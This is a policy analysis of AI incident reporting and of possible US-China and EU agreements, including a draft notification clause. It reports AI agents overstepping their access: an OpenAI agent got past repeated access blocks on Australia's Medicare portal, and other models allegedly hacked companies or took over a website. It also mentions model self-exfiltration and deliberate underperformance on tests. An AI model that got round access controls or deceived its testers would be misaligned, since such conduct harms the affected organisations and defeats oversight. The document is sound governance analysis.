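The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, it then bypassed repeated access blocks on the Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the Australian government's disclosure that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The agent also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI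 found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
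| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI therefore took 29 days to tell the agency after recording the breach, and the email arrived 83 days after the breach itself.

The EU's code gives the strongest argument that OpenAI had to report. The agent carried out a cyberattack, so the five-day limit applies if the attack was serious enough. In that case, with the five days counted from 12 August, the first report to the AI Office was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

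OpenAI would have a good reply, because the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other meaning in the code, and the breach probably led to none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Nobody was hurt, the portal suffered no irreversible disruption, and there was no sign that the agent had taken personal data.

Whether the Act covers this agent depends on which model it ran on, because the Act applies to OpenAI only through the models the company places on the EU market. The code covers a model throughout its lifecycle and treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. If the agent ran on a version of a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the code would still apply despite the missing safeguards. If it ran on a new, unreleased model, OpenAI would have a stronger argument that the Act doesn't cover it. The victim's location probably matters less,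 since the definition doesn't require the harm to happen in the EU.

California's law almost certainly didn't require a report, because the breach injured nobody and was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If the breach had qualified, the report would have been due on 27 August. New York's law was not yet in force. OpenAI could have reported the flaw to the federal clearinghouse, but it didn't have to.

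The Chinese rules would not have helped much even if the portal had belonged to a Chinese province. An internal agent is not a public service, so Article 14 wouldn't apply. The agency that ran the portal would have had four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, but a breach without lost personal data or large costs would probably fall below that grade. The agency would also have had to notice the break-in before it could report it, and Services Australia seems to have learned of this one from OpenAI.

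So only the EU's rules might have required a report, and that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. None of the duties compared above requires telling a foreign government. Confidentiality rules also limit what the AI Office may pass on, so OpenAI could have met every deadline in the code without the Australian government being told. A notification agreement between governments would have to add a duty to tell foreign governments.

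OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Article 73 and the code both address this problem by calling for an early report that can be incomplete. They deal less well with the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because their deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that rarely checks its logs therefore gets more time than one that checks them every day. The code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, but the Medicare breach wouldn't have been in any of them.

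### Does a break-in count as a serious incident?

The same uncertainty affects incidents closer to Europe. OpenAI reported its models' July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to, since the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

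The narrow reading fits the words of Article 3(49) better. But it would make the code's five-day limit almost redundant, because a cybersecurity breach that also caused a death or serious damage would already have its own deadline. The experts who wrote the code clearly expected companies to report serious breaches whether or not they caused such harm. The EU could settle the question by adding serious breaches to the Act's definition.

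Until then, the company makes the first decision, and OpenAI's record is mixed. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a May incident in which thousands of agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

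The AI Office can request more information when the documents a company volunteers are insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and it asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. This power makes the narrow definition less damaging, but only for incidents the AI Office already knows about.

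### Near misses and events inside a laboratory

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If Heron tried to break into a hospital's network and a firewall stopped it, the developer would learn something important about Heron, but the code wouldn't require a report. Signatories have to include data on near misses only if the data may be connected to a serious incident that did happen. Reporting under the Chinese cybersecurity rules also depends on actual damage, and California's law would cover the attempt only if Heron had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

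The European Commission's draft guidance warns that without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that need no action. The volume could be large, because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million included a blocked attempt to break into something, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

But waiting for harm is a poor way to learn about a technology whose worst accidents may do great damage. Regulators could ask for periodic summaries of near misses, with details of only the most serious. Aviation has long had separate, confidential systems for reporting near misses. California already has a similar requirement for risks from companies' internal use of AI. Normally every three months, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

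The other texts differ on whether they cover incidents inside a laboratory. The EU code does in principle, and a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer during training would trigger the five-day reporting deadline. Article 73 covers only systems on the market, and China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This is sensible because developers run such tests to find deception, but a developer could describe a wide range of experiments as such tests.

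Under the EU code, the model's provider has the duty to report and is merely asked to make reporting easier for others. An outside tester may be the first to know that a model has broken into a company, but has no duty under the code to tell anyone. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while another laboratory was testing it, and Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

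## What governments have already agreed

China, the EU and the US have accepted several of the same international texts on AI, but no AI treaty binds all three. The only treaty in the table below is the Council of Europe's, which China has not signed. The other texts are declarations, resolutions and understandings between leaders, which a government can abandon without breaking any law.

| Text | Who accepted it | Does it bind? | Who can check? | Use so far |
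|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | China, the EU, the US and 26 other countries | No | Nobody | Further summits and an expert report on AI risks |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | No | Nobody | Mostly a reference for later UN texts |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | No | Nobody | Chinese workshops for officials from poorer countries |
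| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The EU and the US signed | Only governments that ratify it | A conference of member governments | The US has not ratified it |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | China and the US | No | Nobody | No known case |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | No | Nobody | Panel appointed in February 2026 |
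| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | China and the US | No | Nobody | One confirmed session, before the summit |
| US-China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | China and the US | No | Nobody | No known alert |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | China and the US, by the American account | No | Nobody | No known case |
| Supply chain pact, November 2026 | The US and eight partners | Probably not | Unclear | Too recent to tell |

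### Declarations, resolutions and one treaty

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. China's TC260, the EU's code of practice and American testers now address much the same dangers. The signatories promised to keep studying and discussing these risks, but even that proved hard to sustain. In February 2025, China and the EU signed the declaration of a later summit in Paris, but the US refused.

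The US-led UN resolution of March 2024, which China co-sponsored, covers more of the overlaps between Chinese, EU and US domestic rules than any other text here. It encourages governments to promote testing before release, ways for users and outsiders to report AI incidents, watermarks or labels on AI-generated content, and respect for copyright and personal data. Since then, China and the EU have both made labels compulsory, while the US still has no general federal labelling rule. The three governments could evidently agree on the wording, but the resolution didn't require any of them to change their laws.

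China's resolution followed in July 2024, with the US as a co-sponsor. It aims to help poorer countries build and use AI, and does not address developers' duties. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which refers to how governments treat foreign companies, not to biased hiring tools. Both resolutions exclude military AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers the labelling of AI-generated content, equality, and the assessment of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that ratify it must apply it to their own authorities and to companies acting for them. They may choose different measures for other companies and can exempt national security. The EU can meet most of these duties through the AI Act. The US signed under President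 Biden, but signing alone doesn't oblige it to carry out the treaty.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the two countries' AI talks modest. One problem, described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, was a mismatch between American technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the meeting partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

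In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this wording. The statement is unrelated to the civilian rules on training data, labels or chatbots, but it shows how an existing domestic policy can anchor an international agreement, at least on the American side. The US had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so Biden promised Xi something the US was already doing. Neither country can check the other's compliance, because satellite images show missile silos but not the software a general relies on.

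Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, called the Lima statement the only concrete AI understanding between the US and China. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, and Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed.

### The road to the September summit

The talks restarted under President Trump. After his visit to China in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low, and in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that a first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts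 as a frontier model.

That first meeting took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September but gave no details of what the two sides discussed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During preparations for the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of significant AI incidents and be more open about them.

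Because AI was added to the trade talks, senior negotiators now discuss it at regular meetings, but tariff disputes could also disrupt those discussions. At the summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may stop too.

There is a small domestic link on the American side, because Bessent's department leads the voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws.

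### Comparing the two readouts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The US list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The American column below is based on reports about the fact sheet in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

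| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to AI" | Risks and benefits of advanced AI |
| Next exchange | "will occur in November 2026" | By November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
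| Choice of term | Not mentioned | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |

The two governments agree most closely on the channel. Neither government's description limits it to "serious" incidents, sets a deadline or requires anyone to send an alert. The Chinese version, which China Economic Net repeated in a commentary on 1 October, uses the word *shijian*. The word can mean any kind of event, and China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents also use it. An official in Beijing could reasonably think first of damaged networks, while a European reader of the English text might think of the deaths and power cuts covered by the AI Act.

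The two governments disagree more clearly about the name. The White House reported that both leaders had chosen "super intelligence". When a journalist asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American term. The ministry did not adopt the term, and Chinese officials still write "artificial intelligence".

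The name could matter if it decided what the channel covers. For example, a fatal driverless taxi crash is an AI incident, but few people would call the taxi superintelligent. For now the difference is probably only stylistic, because Trump's order of 29 September gave the new term the same legal scope as the old one. If the US later adopts a narrower definition, the two governments could disagree about what to report.

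Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which is not in China's eight points (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). This could cover almost anything from bioterrorism to offensive chatbot replies, and he did not explain what either government would do.

Xi also said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Wang repeated this in October and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). TC260's framework contains the same principle, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

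### Did the November dialogue happen?

It is not publicly known whether the US and China held the AI talks promised for November. On 17 November, the day before Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the two governments had not announced a separate date for the talks. Bessent had earlier said that officials would discuss procedures for warning each other about AI incidents when they met in Shenzhen. He went there with Trump, and AI was on the leaders' agenda. But by early December, neither government appeared to have published a date, a list of participants or a joint result for a November session. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised talks, or the talks may be late.

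The only known AI result from Shenzhen is the understanding on military decisions. The most basic questions about the incident channel remain open:

- The threshold: neither government has defined which incidents deserve an alert.
- The staff: no public document names the office that would send or receive one, or says whether anyone would answer at night.
- The response: a government that receives an alert has no agreed next step, such as confirming receipt or sharing technical data.

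Bessent has said the aim is to give each government a direct way to warn the other quickly about a serious incident with its own models. He also wants the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. Neither subject appears in China's public summary. Both countries already have pre-release checks, but the overlap is awkward because China's deal mostly with chatbot output and the American ones are voluntary.

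Suppose Heron, the hypothetical chatbot from the earlier comparison, breaks into a power company's network in Guangdong during an internal test in San Francisco. If the power company notices, it has to alert Chinese officials within an hour. They would see an attack on critical infrastructure from an American address. The developer may know it was an accident, but no general federal law requires it to tell the US government. Chinese officials could then use the new channel to demand an explanation from American officials, who wouldn't have one.

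Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. He compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and argues that the US and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Both sides also have to answer when the other calls. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

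Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder this. The need for secrecy makes incidents particularly hard to discuss. To explain how Heron broke into the network, American officials might have to describe a flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Chinese officials would face the same risk in explaining an incident to the US.

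Both governments publicly committed at the summit to creating a channel for AI incidents, so dismissing it as an empty announcement after two months seems too harsh. Their planned memorandum on military crisis communication could give them a model for running the channel. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to keep the relationship stable for longer. The leaders also planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which gives officials an informal deadline.

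### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China does not seem to have published its own account, so the evidence for what exactly was agreed is one American official's television interview.

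*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are two different rules. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first but not the second. An AI system that launched an invasion would break both.

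"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the two governments used in Lima. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved in the decision but may not control it. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control.

The understanding does not build on any of the civilian rules, and the AI Act expressly excludes systems used only for military purposes. The nearest American text is a 2023 Pentagon directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. That standard gives commanders more freedom than a rule requiring a human to take part in every decision. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

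### Brussels, the UN and Shanghai

The EU is not part of the US-China channel, although it places the strongest duty on developers to report incidents. It talks to China through the High-Level Digital Dialogue, which began in 2020. At the second meeting, in Beijing in September 2023, the two sides discussed AI alongside online platforms, industrial data and unsafe products sold online, but made no joint commitment on AI. The lack of a commitment is a little odd, because Chinese and EU law are most alike on labels and training data records, where a technical agreement would be easiest to write. The US and China have gone further on incidents, where their domestic rules have much less in common.

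China says it prefers to work through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality. They summarise research but can't inspect companies or give governments orders. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

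The UN panel could help governments agree on what the evidence shows about hacking or loss of control, but it doesn't draw on the reporting or testing that domestic rules require. The US also opposes the panel, which its delegation called an overreach by the UN. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the US and Paraguay voted against.

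This makes China's recent interest in a bilateral channel look like a change of approach. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was adjusting its position, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. The journalist said China had long favoured broad multilateral cooperation, including ethical rules, while the new mechanism seemed closer to the narrow American focus on safety and warnings. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel, and Xinhua reported that he also welcomed contact with the US through the AI dialogue. China evidently wants both, and Guo did not say which would take priority if they conflicted.

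China has also been building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and a journalist described it as recently founded in a question in September 2026. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It is unclear whether all 28 have joined the organisation, and neither the US nor the EU is known to have joined. A charter would normally bind members to the organisation's procedures, but it need not include any rules for AI developers. The organisation's declared aims are closer to China's UN resolution on helping poorer countries than to pre-release tests or incident reports.

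### The supply chain pact

In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the US joined eight partners in an agreement aimed at risks from China. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks. A journalist who asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the agreement called it a declaration, which suggests that it isn't a binding treaty, and put the number of partners at nine. The US had started a similar grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

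The pact relies on different domestic laws from the safety texts. Governments can protect AI supplies with export controls, investment screening and purchasing rules, none of which requires a developer to test a model or label a video. The pact also gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust American safety proposals. If the US asks for more openness about incidents while organising other countries against Chinese technology, they may wonder how the US would use the information.

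Rivals have cooperated on safety before while restricting trade. The US and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, but Washington and Moscow still set up a hotline in 1963 because their fear of an accidental nuclear war outweighed their reluctance to talk. It is harder to judge whether American and Chinese leaders fear an AI accident that much.

Yicai reported that at a press conference on 16 November, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive" circles in AI and to drawing lines by ideology. Asked whether the pact would affect the coming summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. The summit went ahead that week.

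## Which overlaps could support an agreement

The September summit gave the US and China a channel for AI incidents but didn't settle what should go through it. Existing domestic rules could help to fill that gap, and could support other agreements too. Similar wording is a poor guide to which rules would work, so it helps to put each overlap through five tests:

1. Existing duty: both governments already impose the duty at home, or at least have a working practice.
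2. Shared meaning: the main terms mean the same thing in both places.
3. Checks without secrets: each government can see whether the other complies without either having to expose sensitive information.
4. No political content: the duty doesn't depend on what people or models may say about politics.
5. Value to rivals: each government gains from the agreement even if they go on competing.

Some failures matter more than others because they are harder to fix. Governments that want an agreement can pass a missing law or write a common definition. They can't easily make a secret safe to share, and careful drafting won't make a government want something that only helps its rival.

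The table lists five possible subjects of an agreement, with the most promising first.

| Subject | Existing duty | Shared meaning | Checks without secrets | No political content | Value to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | EU, and partly China | No, but a narrow definition is possible | Partly | Yes, if it leaves out illegal content | High |
| Technical marks on AI content | China and the EU | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Moderate |
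| Test methods for weapons and cyber risks | Binding in the EU, voluntary practice elsewhere | Partly | Only for general methods | Yes | High for general methods |
| Training data records | China and the EU | Mostly | No | Partly | Low |
| Anti-discrimination rules | All three, with different content | No | Partly | No | Low |

### Why incidents come first

Incident notification ranks first because rivals need it most, although its legal basis is weak. The US has no general federal duty to report incidents, and China's rules mostly cover damaged networks and illegal content. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how AI agents could hack into an adversary's critical infrastructure, or into military and nuclear command systems connected to it. Since 2022, US nuclear policy has left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, so each government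 has a strong interest in learning quickly that a break-in was an accident.

A government can't tell whether a foreign laboratory has reported everything. But the victim of a break-in has its own evidence, such as server logs, and may find out that the foreign government didn't disclose it. This is only a partial check, because victims may miss a break-in. Australia's Medicare agency seems to have learned of its break-in from OpenAI.

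Technical marks are the easiest overlap to check. If Chinese testers made 300 images with a European service and found the agreed mark in all of them, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its images lacked the mark, provided the service treated them like other customers. They wouldn't need to see anything secret. However, marks do little to prevent disasters. They help people recognise a fake video, but they don't stop a model from attacking a power grid, and a government that wants to spread fakes abroad can use a generator that leaves no mark.

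Test methods for weapons and cyber risks are more valuable but harder to share. A good test for biological weapons contains questions that could help a terrorist, and its results show how capable a model is. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to plant a backdoor. They judge joint evaluations and shared infrastructure riskier than shared protocols and research on verification.

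Governments could therefore share their testing procedures but keep the test questions to themselves. A procedure might cover how long testers should try to get around a model's refusals, how to detect when a model deliberately does badly, and how to report uncertain results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to have a similar exchange in mind on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

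China and the United States would first have to agree on what they are testing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that the Chinese think tank CAICT had put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American testers asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon. CAICT's 2026 benchmark and TC260's latest framework have moved closer to the American approach, although neither is binding.

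The rules on training data records have the closest wording of the five overlaps but would make a poor safety agreement. China and the EU could design a common form so that companies wrote one document for both regulators, but this would save work without making models safer. To check that the other side enforced the rule, a regulator would need to read foreign companies' confidential records. The Chinese records might also show which sources a company had dropped for political reasons.

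Anti-discrimination rules come last. Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents from 2024 and earlier and rated the American and Chinese overlap on bias as moderate, partly because both countries' documents mentioned ethnicity, sex and religion. Since then, US federal policy on AI bias has shifted its focus from unequal outcomes to political slant. The governments could still agree on something narrow, such as a ban on deducting points from job applicants for being female. But a biased hiring tool in Shanghai does little harm to anyone in Chicago, so they seem to have little need for a treaty on this.

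### The ranking for each group of governments

The order changes with who is negotiating.

| Rank | US and China | EU and China | EU and US | Multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident notification | Technical marks | Test methods | Incident notification |
| 2 | Test methods | Incident notification | Incident notification | Technical marks |
| 3 | Technical marks | Training data records | Technical marks | Test methods |
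| 4 | Training data records | Test methods | Training data records | Training data records |
| 5 | Anti-discrimination | Anti-discrimination | Anti-discrimination | Anti-discrimination |

The US and China share few binding rules but have the most political will. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that this competition would not harm the understanding on military AI.

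One good week is limited evidence that US-China relations will stay warm. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain them. An incident channel would therefore be safer with its own staff and budget than as an item in the trade talks.

The EU and Chinese texts are much closer to each other, though diplomacy between the two is much quieter. They could start with technical marks. Each could promise that platforms under its rules will preserve the other's metadata, and they could agree on whose certificates to trust. Training data records rank above test methods for this pair only because China has no binding duty to test for weapons or cyber risks. If the CAC added one, test methods should rank above the records.

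The EU and the US deal with many of the same companies, and OpenAI already reports some incidents to the EU's AI Office. An agreement between them could start with test methods, because both examine the same models for similar dangers and risk less by sharing the results with each other than with China. A network of government AI safety institutes that included the US and the EU has already run a pilot test with software built by two of its members, as Bucknall and colleagues describe.

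A more ambitious step would be mutual recognition, in which each regulator accepts the other's tests instead of repeating them. The EU and the US already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies in a foreign country to assess high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with that country. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Office could accept a test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, as part of a developer's evidence.

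But this recognition would save work only for US developers complying with EU rules, because the US has no testing requirement that a European test could satisfy. The AI Office would also struggle to rely on a score from the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 without knowing what the benchmark measured. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, also wants countries to recognise each other's tests, but China and the EU would first have to start testing for the same dangers.

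Incident notification has the widest appeal in a multilateral agreement, because a country without any AI companies can still be the victim of an incident, as Australia was. Most members would receive warnings without having to send any. Technical marks come second, partly because the UN resolution of March 2024 already encourages them. Test methods become less suitable as the group grows, because each new member could leak sensitive details.

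The US would be the hardest member to recruit. It voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in September the Trump administration criticised AI developers for "globalist governance" proposals, as Al-Sayed notes. A smaller group could begin without the US, but many of the leading developers are based there.

### A draft notification clause

The following clause is a worked example that no government has proposed. It covers break-ins because a victim can easily mistake one for an attack by a foreign state.

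1. This article applies when an AI system breaks into a computer network in another Party's territory, or is likely to do so, and a person or company under a Party's jurisdiction developed or ran the system. It does not apply to the content of text, images, sound or video.
2. Each Party shall require developers to report such an event to it within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. That Party shall notify the affected Party within a further 24 hours, even if it does not yet know the cause.
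4. The notice shall give the time of the event, the network affected and the steps the developer has taken to stop the system. It shall state whether the event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It need not include model weights, source code or training data.
5. A Party that suspects such an event may ask another Party about it. The other Party shall acknowledge the question within one hour and answer as soon as it can.
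6. Each Party shall keep a contact point open day and night.
7. The affected Party shall keep the notice confidential, except where it must warn others, and shall not treat it as an admission of fault.
8. A Party may leave this agreement with one year's notice.

The clause describes the event instead of naming it because the White House text uses the term "SI incidents" and the Chinese text uses "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

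The wording on accidents in paragraph 4 follows a hotline proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The one-hour rule addresses a problem that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University describes in the same article. She says Chinese officials avoid talking to the US until their leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A junior officer could acknowledge a question without deciding anything, although the clause can't force anyone to answer the phone.

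The next table compares each element with domestic rules and with the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

| Element | China | European Union | United States (federal) | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious damage to networks or data, whatever the cause | Serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, under the code | None | Release of radioactive material that could affect another country's safety |
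| Company's report to its own government | Only from the operator of the damaged network | Article 55 and the code | None | None, so governments rely on their own nuclear laws |
| Deadline | 1 to 4 hours | 5 days under the code | None | "Forthwith" |
| Notice to a foreign government | None | None, though Article 78 allows sharing under a confidentiality arrangement | None | Article 2 |
| Contact point day and night | None in the AI rules | None in the AI rules | None in the AI rules | Article 7 |
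| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | No terms for incidents in Order 14409 | Only for information that the sender gives in confidence |

The duty to tell a foreign government, which is the purpose of the clause, is the only element with no domestic support in China, the EU or the US. The US also lacks the company reports that a notice to a foreign government would depend on.

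Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical chatbot, discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that Heron has broken into a power company in Guangdong. US officials would hear by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and Chinese officials by 9 a.m. on Wednesday (ignoring time zones). If the power company had raised the alarm on Monday, Chinese officials could face what looked like an American attack for almost two days before the notice arrived.

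Paragraph 5 is meant for those two days. Chinese officials could ask about the attack on Monday, and American officials could call the few companies that run such models. The Americans might soon have an answer, or could at least reply that their government had not ordered the attack and was investigating.

A multilateral version of the clause would also have helped Australia. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the Australian government would have received notice by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI's email. But the clause has a weakness that the EU code shares, which is that its deadlines start only when the developer discovers an event.

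A government could also abuse the clause by attacking a rival and reporting the attack as an accident. The notice would have to contain details that the victim could compare with its own logs, so lying would carry some risk of being caught, but the victim might not be able to prove that the report was false.

### The nuclear precedent

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) at a special session in Vienna of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes the safe use of nuclear energy. The convention came into force on 27 October 1986, after only three countries had agreed to be bound.

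Some of the convention's rules would suit AI. It covers accidents at facilities belonging to companies as well as governments. A government must report whatever information it has about the time, place and nature of an accident, its known or assumed cause and how it is likely to develop. It must also send updates and respond promptly to questions from affected countries. Governments may report accidents that the convention doesn't cover. Regional organisations can join on matters where their members have given them authority, so a similar AI convention could admit the EU.

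The convention doesn't define how much radiation is significant for another country's safety, which suggests that the US and China could start using their channel before they agree on an exact threshold. But nuclear officials already had common units for radiation and decades of research on how doses affect people. AI officials have no accepted unit for how dangerous a break-in is, so they would probably need at least a list of examples.

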